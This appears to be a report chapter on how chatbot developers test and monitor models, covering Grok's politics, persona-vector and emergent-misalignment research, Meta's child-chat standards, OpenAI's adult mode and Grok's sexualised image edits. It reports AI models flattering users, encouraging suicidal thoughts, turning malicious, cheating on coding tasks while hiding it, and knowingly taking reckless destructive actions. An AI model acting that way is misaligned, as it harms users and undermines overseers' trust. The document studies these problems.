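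Another reply is that xAI was adjusting Grok's politics. The New York Times tested how Grok's answers changed with the prompt and found that xAI's updates had moved them to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. After one edit, Grok claimed that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, though the evidence on political violence can't have changed much over a weekend. xAI could answer that its earlier prompt had been biased too, and that publishing its prompts had at least exposed them to such criticism. But a change of direction doesn't show that the new answers were more accurate, and Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

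One of xAI's own tests measures truth-seeking better than Grok's willingness to offend does. The company takes a real question, such as what Grok thinks of UFO sightings, and writes two versions, one from a user who believes aliens exist and one from a user who believes they don't. Grok 4.20's replies differed substantially in 35% of these pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. Some of those differences may be harmless, because a believer and a sceptic can need different explanations. Still, the result suggests that Grok's answers depended on the user's beliefs about as much in April 2026 as they had the previous summer.

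## Finding a persona inside the model: the persona vector experiments

A developer can test what a chatbot writes and also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes to predict the next word. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, published a method for finding persona vectors, the directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Activations can shift before any test prompt produces a bad reply, so measuring them might help a company decide whether to release an update.

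### From a description to a direction

The method starts with a description in words. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an independent summary of the work, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the name of a trait and a short definition. Claude wrote pairs of system prompts, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite, and 40 neutral questions, such as one about how to treat animals. The model under study then answered each question ten times under each prompt. The researchers averaged its activations at one layer over the replies that showed the trait, did the same for the replies that did not, and subtracted:

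v = mean(a with trait) − mean(a without trait)

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of replies share, such as their language or sentence structure.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the sycophantic replies average (5, 6) and the others average (2, 2). Then v = (3, 4), which has a length of 5. To find out how sycophantic a new reply is, the developer calculates how far its activation a lies along v:

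projection = (a · v) / |v|

For a = (4, 3), the projection is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4.8. The sycophantic average has a projection of 7.8 and the ordinary average 2.8, so the new reply lies 40% of the way from ordinary to sycophantic.

The developer can also use the vector to change the model's behaviour, a technique called steering. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In the example, moving (4, 3) back two units along v gives (2.8, 1.4), which has a projection of 2.8, the ordinary value.

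Chen and colleagues worked with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that the method also works for other traits, such as politeness, humour and apathy.

### Four uses for a persona vector

The first use was monitoring. The researchers gave the models different system prompts and measured the projection at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Higher projections generally meant that the reply showed the trait more strongly. This measurement would suit a failure like Grok's in July 2025, when a few lines in the system prompt changed the bot's tone. xAI could have compared the projections under the old and new prompts without grading any replies, although it would still have needed hostile threads to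 test the prompts on.

Steering a finished model by subtracting a vector also reduced the trait, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering can reduce a model's recall of recently learned facts even more. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts that postdated its original training data. Its accuracy on questions about those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more in general. When the researchers subtracted enough of the hallucination vector to undo this side effect, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%.

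The researchers got better results when they steered during training, adding the vector for the unwanted trait instead of subtracting it. For example, if the training replies correspond to a sycophancy projection of 6 and the model starts at 3, ordinary training would adjust the model's weights to raise its projection by 3. If the developer adds the vector to supply those 3 units during training, the weights don't need to change in that direction. When the developer then removes the vector, the model's projection returns to 3. Anthropic loosely compares this "preventative steering" to a vaccine.

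On the new facts, preventative steering brought hallucination down to its original level, with accuracy at 79%. The model therefore still lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on the facts it was supposed to learn, but its MMLU score did not fall. Chen and Arditi also tried the method on harmless medical data, to see what would happen if a developer used it as a routine precaution, and again found almost no effect on MMLU.

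The fourth use was screening training data. The researchers compared the replies in a dataset with those the model would have written itself, and projected the difference onto the persona vector. Across eight datasets, a larger projection predicted a larger increase in the trait after training. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's* reports that the screening caught samples that a language model acting as a judge had missed.

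This screening would have only partly helped OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI blamed the sycophancy of that month's update largely on reward signals, and reinforcement learning has no fixed set of replies to screen in advance. A developer could adapt the method by comparing high-reward and low-reward replies.

### How bad advice about cars can produce a villain

OpenAI's researchers also found personas in a model's activations, while studying an effect called emergent misalignment. Other researchers had discovered this effect when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked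 for quick ways to make money.

To find out what the bad training had changed in GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the training and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misbehaviour.

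The strongest feature, which they named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the normal GPT-4o made the model give malicious responses, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed such responses. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. If it is then trained on thousands of wrong answers, it can easily fit them by strengthening a character who would give such answers, which also strengthens that character's other habits. In this case, training on fewer than 200 examples of correct code removed nearly all the misbehaviour.

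The finding most relevant to release decisions is that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared in the tests only once 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive in other tests.

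Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early-warning system, but they acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could easily recognise it, and the training was short and narrow. An update like the one OpenAI released in April 2025 combines many changes, any of which might alter thousands of features for harmless reasons. When the researchers measured features on the training data alone, without using the misbehaviour test, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that rose most. However, somebody would have had to read through that list and recognise which features mattered.

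OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become less active after the bad training. Several corresponded to a helpful assistant, and steering showed that they contributed to good behaviour. So the model had moved away from its usual character as well as towards a villain.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this distance from the usual character in three larger open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and calculated a vector for each role. The roles differed most in how much they resembled the model's default assistant. The researchers therefore defined an "assistant axis" as the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average over the roles it plays.

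The researchers then tracked the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them on the nature of AI and their own self-awareness. In one conversation with a user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

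A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which explained between 53% and 77% of the variation. This suggests that changing the subject could bring the model back, but a user who is losing touch with reality is unlikely to do that, and their next message depends partly on what the model just said.

To limit drift, the researchers used a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the projection onto the axis:

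h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1. If τ is 3 and the projection is 4, nothing changes. If the projection is 1, the formula adds 2 units along the axis to bring the projection up to 3. Capping probably does less damage than ordinary steering, which shifts every activation, because it changes nothing while the model is behaving like the assistant.

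In tests on Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% when a prompt told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the settings that did best on these same measures, so another developer should expect a somewhat smaller benefit. Capping also reduced harm when they tried it on individual conversations in which drift had led to trouble.

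### What later tests confirmed

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B, whose developers had published copies saved at many points in its training. Usable vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of the initial training on text and could still steer the finished chatbot. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

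A model can learn what flattery sounds like long before it starts to flatter, so this is consistent with the finding by Yao and colleagues that open models rarely abandon a stated answer under pressure until the later stages of training. Later training then affects how readily the model takes on a flatterer's character. In OLMo-3, steering towards evil or sycophancy had less effect after a stage in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

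In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy and hallucination were easy to strengthen in both. Traits that the models already showed strongly, such as patience, hardly changed. For evil, the standard method failed on gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the malicious replies needed for the average, so the researchers had to estimate the direction from a related model. This makes a trait harder for developers to measure in a model that reliably refuses to show it.

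The least reassuring results concern preventative steering. Tang, Murillo and colleagues repeated the method on Chen and colleagues' two models and the larger Qwen2.5-14B in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They trained the models on sycophantic or hallucinated replies, with and without the vector. Without it, the trait scores rose to 89–100%. The table shows the scores with the strongest steering they tried, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

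| Model | Sycophancy score, steered | Hallucination score, steered | Harmful requests that succeeded after hallucination training, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

MMLU scores barely changed, as Chen and Arditi had found, but most of the unwanted trait remained in five of the six cases. The trait may have persisted because Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi had steered every layer in their follow-up.

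The hallucination vector changed the models' willingness to refuse harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, because the earlier training on hallucinated replies seems to have damaged the refusals. The sycophancy vector had mostly smaller effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results. For example, the 14B model's HarmBench score did not change, but the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled on another test rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed all of these changes. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

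### Can one direction capture a trait?

A projection reduces thousands of numbers to one, so very different activations can have the same projection. In the two-dimensional example, (6, 1.5) and (4, 3) both have a projection of 4.8. Lu and colleagues found that their models were about equally far from the assistant when playing an angel or a demon, but gave more harmful replies as the demon. A developer who measured only that distance could not have told the two personas apart.

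Sycophancy has a similar problem because it covers several behaviours. A vector built from examples of effusive praise might miss a model's tendency to accept a user's delusions, which Nicholls and colleagues scored separately. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of prompting for a trait produced vectors that captured different aspects of it, so the choice of examples is important.

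A separate vector for each behaviour would help with measurement, but the vectors often interfere with each other when a developer steers with more than one. Zeng and colleagues applied every pair of 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B. Both traits came through in 64 of the 171 pairs. One trait dominated in 67 pairs, and in the other 40 both were much weaker than when applied alone.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered models playing strategic games and found that their rhetoric could diverge from their actual strategy. A vector that makes a model sound more cooperative may therefore leave its decisions largely unchanged. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards conscientiousness, an apparently good trait, pushed its activations away from refusal, perhaps because a conscientious assistant finishes whatever task it receives. The same geometric account did not fully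 explain combinations of traits in Qwen3.5-9B.

These findings are a stronger argument against steering than against measurement. A measure can be useful without capturing a whole trait, as long as it rises when the dangerous behaviour does. The developer can check this by projecting activations onto the persona vector from conversations that human raters have already scored, including long ones with deluded users. Zeng and colleagues likewise recommend persona vectors more for examining models than for controlling them, and advise against steering models directly in therapy, education, law or medicine without expert review and human oversight.

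### Whether developers use it before release

No developer appears to have reported using a persona vector, a persona feature or the assistant axis to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic comes closest. In 2025 it suggested that persona vectors could help with future versions of Claude, according to VentureBeat. It now studies its models' activations as part of its assessments, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on sycophancy, persona traits related to alignment, and its findings about the model's internals.

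According to *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used persona vectors related to rigour to analyse the model's reckless actions. Anthropic withheld the model from general release, but gave the large increase in its capabilities as the reason. It released Fable 5, the public version of the later Mythos 5, despite reporting in the card covering both that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. The model's activations indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

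Anthropic has also planned to use steering in a product, though not to adjust a persona. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company announced that Fable 5 would secretly limit its help with developing frontier models, using steering vectors among other methods. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after users objected.

OpenAI's follow-up research, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), describes a way to trace a bad reply to the features behind it. This could help engineers find the cause of a fault that a test has revealed, which is easier than deciding from the features alone that a model is unfit for release.

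Cost is unlikely to hold developers back. Zeng and colleagues needed roughly ten hours on a single graphics processor to examine one trait in a small model, and even a much larger bill would be minor for a company that trains frontier models. Deciding which projection is too high is harder. A developer could compare a new version with the previous one, but training also changes the overall size of the activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to rescale their steering to make different stages of the same model comparable.

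Outsiders also could not easily check the result, because measuring a persona vector requires access to the model's activations, which companies do not give to users of ChatGPT or Claude. Anyone can still send a chatbot test prompts and grade its replies.

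## Whether a chatbot may be sexual: Meta's internal standards and OpenAI's adult mode

Developers have to decide which replies are wrong before they can grade a chatbot's replies. Meta and OpenAI both had to decide this for romantic and sexual conversation, and staff at both companies warned of the risks before any launch. Meta released its chatbots in early 2024 and cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters two years later. OpenAI announced erotica for adults in October 2025 and shelved the plan five months later without releasing anything.

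### What Meta's standards allowed

Meta set out its rules for chatbots in an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters reviewed the document and published its findings in August 2025. The document defined which replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

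Under these standards, a bot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The standards classed as acceptable a reply in which the bot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old in affectionate terms. They forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but the rule, as Reuters quoted it, did not cover teenagers.

Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Perhaps none of them read every example in a text that long. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples erroneous and said Meta's policies prohibit sexualising children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. He admitted that the company had enforced these policies inconsistently. Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them, but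 it did not change other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

The document was stricter about pictures of a real adult. Meta's image generator had to refuse requests for a nude Taylor Swift. If a user asked for a topless picture of her, the generator could instead produce one of her holding an enormous fish.

### How a written standard decides a release

Contractors who rate a model's replies during training use a standard like Meta's to tell good replies from bad ones. Testers later use it to pass or fail each reply, and they can fail a model only for what the standard forbids.

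The same replies can pass or fail a pre-release test depending on what the standard forbids. Suppose testers hold 500 conversations in which the user says she is 14 and starts to flirt. The bot flirts back in 200 of them and becomes sexually explicit in another five. The failure rate is 1% if the standard forbids only explicit replies, and 41% if it also forbids flirting with minors. A company that blocks any launch with a failure rate above 2% would release the model under the first standard but not the second.

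A tester may find the 200 flirtatious replies alarming, but under the first standard that is only her opinion, much like the unease OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o. Later controls are unlikely to catch the replies either, because a classifier built from the same definitions will allow them and staff who monitor the product will not count them as an incident.

Stone's explanation suggests that Meta had two sets of rules, a general policy that prohibited such conversations and worked examples that permitted some of them. A contractor who has to choose between the two will probably follow the example, because it is closer to the reply he is rating. Deleting the example corrects his future ratings but does not change a model that Meta has already trained on the old ones.

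It is reasonable to write such a document, because contractors rating hundreds of replies need borderline examples to know how to apply a rule like "protect children". Meta also noted in the standards that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But if that minimum determines which models pass, it is the release standard, even if Meta would prefer better replies.

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, pointed out that a platform that lets users post troubling material is in a different position from one that produces it. Rules for a chatbot should therefore probably be stricter than rules for users' posts. Willison, in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called documents like Meta's internal standards some of the best available guides to how AI systems can be expected to behave, and asked the companies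 to be more open about them. Publishing the rules would also be a check on what they allow, since Meta's lawyers would be unlikely to approve the example of the eight-year-old for publication. The model spec that Meta promised in April 2026 could provide this check if its examples are as specific as those in the internal document.

### What Meta's staff had warned about

The Reuters report led to questions in the US Senate. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every version of the standards, the guidelines for evaluators and a list of known gaps. He also asked who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect. Senator Ed Markey repeated an earlier call for Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots.

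Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes internal Meta messages from a court filing that became public in January 2026. The filing was part of a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general against Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it advisable or defensible to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

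According to one message, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least" younger teens and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that staff were working on romantic chatbots that users under 18 could use.

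Zuckerberg wrote none of these documents. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking, and said that even the selected messages showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit AI characters. He has a point, and the messages don't fully support the headline about "sex-talking bots for minors". But Zuckerberg's reported instruction didn't cover romance that stopped short of explicit sex, and the standards that Reuters saw had the same gap. Meta's safety staff had raised the subject while the company was still setting its policy.

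A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026. According to Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026), the state argued, among other things, that Meta's protections against sexual abuse and trafficking were weak and that its recommendation algorithms put adults in contact with teenagers. The verdict therefore doesn't settle who was right about the chatbots.

### What teenagers can use now

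In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents turn off one-on-one chats between their teenagers and AI characters. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, added that Meta applies its teen protections to users who claim to be adults if it suspects, based on its software, that they are younger. The announcement came 19 months after the employees' messages about the rejected parental controls.

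In January 2026 Meta went further and suspended access to AI characters worldwide for teenagers and suspected teenagers until an updated version was ready. They could still use the general assistant, Meta AI, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. Expansión noted that the suspension coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial.

In tests that Common Sense Media ran in late 2025 and early 2026, Meta AI and Grok both sometimes sent teenagers explicit or sexualised content, so Meta's August revision of its standards was evidently not enough. Meta has since used the criteria for films suitable from age 13 to guide the design of its AI for teenagers, and has given parents a stricter setting. Parents in five countries can also see which topics their children raised with Meta AI in the past week, though not the conversations, according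 to Infobae's *Padres y tutores ya pueden ver qué temas consultan sus hijos* (2026). The categories it lists include school, travel and health, but none is about romance, so if a teenager co-wrote a love scene with Meta AI, a parent might see the topic as "writing".

### OpenAI's ban and the case for lifting it

In early 2021, OpenAI executives noticed that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the company's models, was sexual. The game sometimes introduced violent sexual exploitation that the player had not asked for, or made a mild scene intense. OpenAI removed the game from its platform and banned erotica in some of its first content policies late that year. Its moderation tools were not precise enough to separate ordinary erotica from scenes of abuse or scenes involving minors. *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a March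 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports this history.

A total ban on erotica is easy to test because every explicit reply is a failure. Once a company permits some erotica, its testers have to judge who is in each scene, whether they consent and how old they are.

In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December, under the principle of treating "adult users like adults". When critics objected, he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). Some employees also worried that a ban on erotica relied on the same reasoning once used to ban gay and transgender themes.

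These arguments are good, and stronger for text than for pictures. Adults can buy erotic novels, and a story about invented characters exposes no real person. OpenAI planned to allow only text and keep its limits on erotic images, voice and video, so the feature would not have produced non-consensual intimate imagery. Adults whom ChatGPT refuses can also go to a smaller company that attracts less scrutiny, or to xAI, which had already given Grok a sexualised companion character called Ani.

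The main objection is that a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to its user. OpenAI's staff listed the risks of compulsive use, emotional over-reliance, a drift towards more extreme material and the crowding out of offline relationships. The company replied that it trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and that it had a plan to monitor long-term effects, but monitoring can detect such harm only after it has begun. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in allowing explicit content, which Altman had suggested would probably increase growth and revenue. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* made a similar point about engagement, and argued that chatbots urgently needed age checks that work at scale.

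### Two ways to get a user's age wrong

Altman's argument applies only to adults, so the plan depended on telling them apart from children. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. If it predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts sexual and romantic role play, among other things. When the user's age is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer experience.

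The system can take a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors. If the system takes 10% of the minors for adults, it exposes 1 million children to adult content. They would make up only about 1% of the accounts it classes as adult, so that group would look almost free of children. The developer can reduce the number by demanding stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but the system will then misjudge more adults:

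| Setting | Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors | All users misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10%, or 1 million | 2%, or 1.8 million | 2.8% |
| Strict | 2%, or 200,000 | 15%, or 13.5 million | 13.7% |

The strict setting makes almost five times as many mistakes but exposes a fifth as many children. A single error rate for all users is therefore a poor measure of safety. A system that classified every user as an adult would be wrong about only 10% of them but would expose every child.

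The reported figures for OpenAI need the same care. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the system had at one point taken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who used ChatGPT each week, though many of them would never have opened an erotic chat. The Financial Times reported an error rate of about 10%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Next Web took this to mean one in ten users of any age, so the two newspapers may have been describing different quantities. OpenAI said that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof.

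The strict setting is the better choice for erotica, because an adult misjudged as a minor can correct the mistake, while a child misjudged as an adult has no reason to. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a misjudged adult can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. Some adults will reasonably dislike doing this before an intimate conversation. OpenAI could still have required the check for erotica alone, so that only people who wanted the feature had to prove their age. If the check wrongly passed 1% of minors, and its mistakes were unrelated to the prediction model's, the number of exposed children in the example would fall from 1 million to 10,000.

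Age prediction also helps only if the rules for minors are sound. Meta's old standards would have allowed a chatbot to flirt with a 14-year-old even if software had correctly identified her age. OpenAI's restrictions for minors do not have this gap because they cover romantic as well as sexual role play.

### From December to no date

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it met its council of advisers on well-being and AI, whose members have backgrounds in fields such as psychology and neuroscience. They had already expressed strong reservations, and at the meeting they learned that the company was going ahead anyway. They unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. One member cited users who had taken their own lives after forming intense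 bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI postponed the launch again in early March. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, the company told Axios that it was prioritising work such as "gains in intelligence" and personality improvements, and that getting adult mode right would take more time. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, and the company confirmed that it was "on hold" (Business Today, 2026).

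The Financial Times gave several reasons. Engineers had struggled to make models produce explicit text reliably after training them to avoid it. Models trained on data with sexual content also described illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. OpenAI had seen a similar problem with AI Dungeon five years earlier, so it could have expected this one before announcing a date. Some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

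It isn't clear which objection was decisive. The advisers' warning was not enough by itself, because OpenAI still planned to launch after the January meeting. OpenAI also kept the plan despite opposition from Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, who later lost her job, as Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. OpenAI says it dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not over her opposition. The Next Web thought the investors might have made the difference. If so, OpenAI reached a cautious decision partly for commercial reasons, and a more profitable feature with the same risks might have gone ahead.

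OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. It could do so without a general launch by giving the feature to a random subset of age-verified adult volunteers and, months later, comparing their loneliness and social lives with those of the volunteers who didn't get it. In September 2026 the company still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

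## Grok's image editor, December 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI planned to limit its adult mode to text, whereas xAI had allowed sexual images since August 2025. In December 2025, xAI began letting X users edit photographs that other people had posted. By early January, Grok's public account was posting thousands of sexualised images an hour. Many showed real women who had not consented, and some appeared to show children.

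### From "spicy" mode to an editor for everyone

In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, which turns written prompts into pictures and videos. It included a "spicy" mode for adult content, according to Fortune (2026). At first xAI did not offer that mode for photographs that users uploaded, as the American privacy group EPIC (2025) acknowledged while criticising the product. This restriction was sensible because an uploaded photograph usually shows a real person, but the tool could still produce nudes that looked like particular people.

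In December 2025 xAI added its image-editing tools to X, letting anyone with an account alter pictures there. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to produce nudity but complied when users asked it to put the person in a photograph into revealing clothes. xAI therefore limited how much skin a picture could show without having a rule to protect the person in it.

Grok also published the result on the network where the original had appeared, often in the same thread. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. In at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts, the user asked for an image.

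A musician in Rio de Janeiro posted a photograph of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw users asking Grok to strip her to a bikini and assumed that the bot would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. Vicens and Satter report her case in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* and compare the editor with earlier undressing programs. Those had been available for years, but mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels, and they usually took some effort or money, whereas X had the photograph, the tool and the audience in one place.

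*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes the pressure behind the December release but does not name the person who approved it. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he pushed staff to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds", which records how long people spend with the chatbot. Former employees said xAI embraced sexual material as part of that effort.

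### What xAI had been told

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The safety teams also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members. A small group of senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced in early December, the month of the release, that they were leaving.

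A person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025, and estimated that the bot complied about 90% of the time. At that rate, a tester who tried two such requests before release would have had a 1 − 0.1² = 99% chance of finding the fault. The estimate comes from one person's memory and predates the December editor, so the true rate could be much lower. Even at 50%, seven requests would have given a 99% chance. xAI hardly needed a test to find the fault, because users had already complained in public. A June post on X about Grok undressing or editing pictures of real women had more than 27 million views.

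xAI had also loosened a control at the training stage. According to three people, it originally told staff reviewing Grok's outputs to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025, the person on the image team had heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine.

Outside groups gave equally specific warnings. On 14 August 2025, a coalition of consumer, privacy and children's groups asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Grok Imagine's role in non-consensual intimate imagery (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"*, 2025). The letter was not addressed to xAI, but experts who follow X's policies told Vicens and Satter that the company had ignored such warnings from civil society. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group The Midas Project signed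 a warning letter that August, said it had described the generator as "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised".

Journalists had also tested the spicy mode that summer. Gizmodo found that prompts about women often produced topless or fully nude figures even when the tester hadn't asked for nudity, while identical prompts about men might only show them taking off a shirt (eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett*). This gave xAI evidence that the model could sexualise a woman without being asked to, which a rule about forbidden requests would not catch.

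xAI had acknowledged the risk by signing the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which lists CSAM and non-consensual intimate images among the risks to identify (AI Forensics, *AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). X's main defence against CSAM was to match pictures against a database of known illegal ones. This could not catch pictures Grok had just made, because they were not in any database, and anyone who knew how the matching worked could have predicted that.

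### Counting the pictures

Interest in the editor rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that day, 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before. The totals in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) come from a company that collects posts on X.

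The best-known estimate of how many were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. In the sample 12,995 were sexualised, or 65%, which scales up to 3,002,712 (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Eleven days have 11 × 24 × 60 = 15,840 minutes, so

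3,002,712 / 15,840 ≈ 190 images a minute

The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. That implies more than 23,000 in total, or one every 41 seconds.

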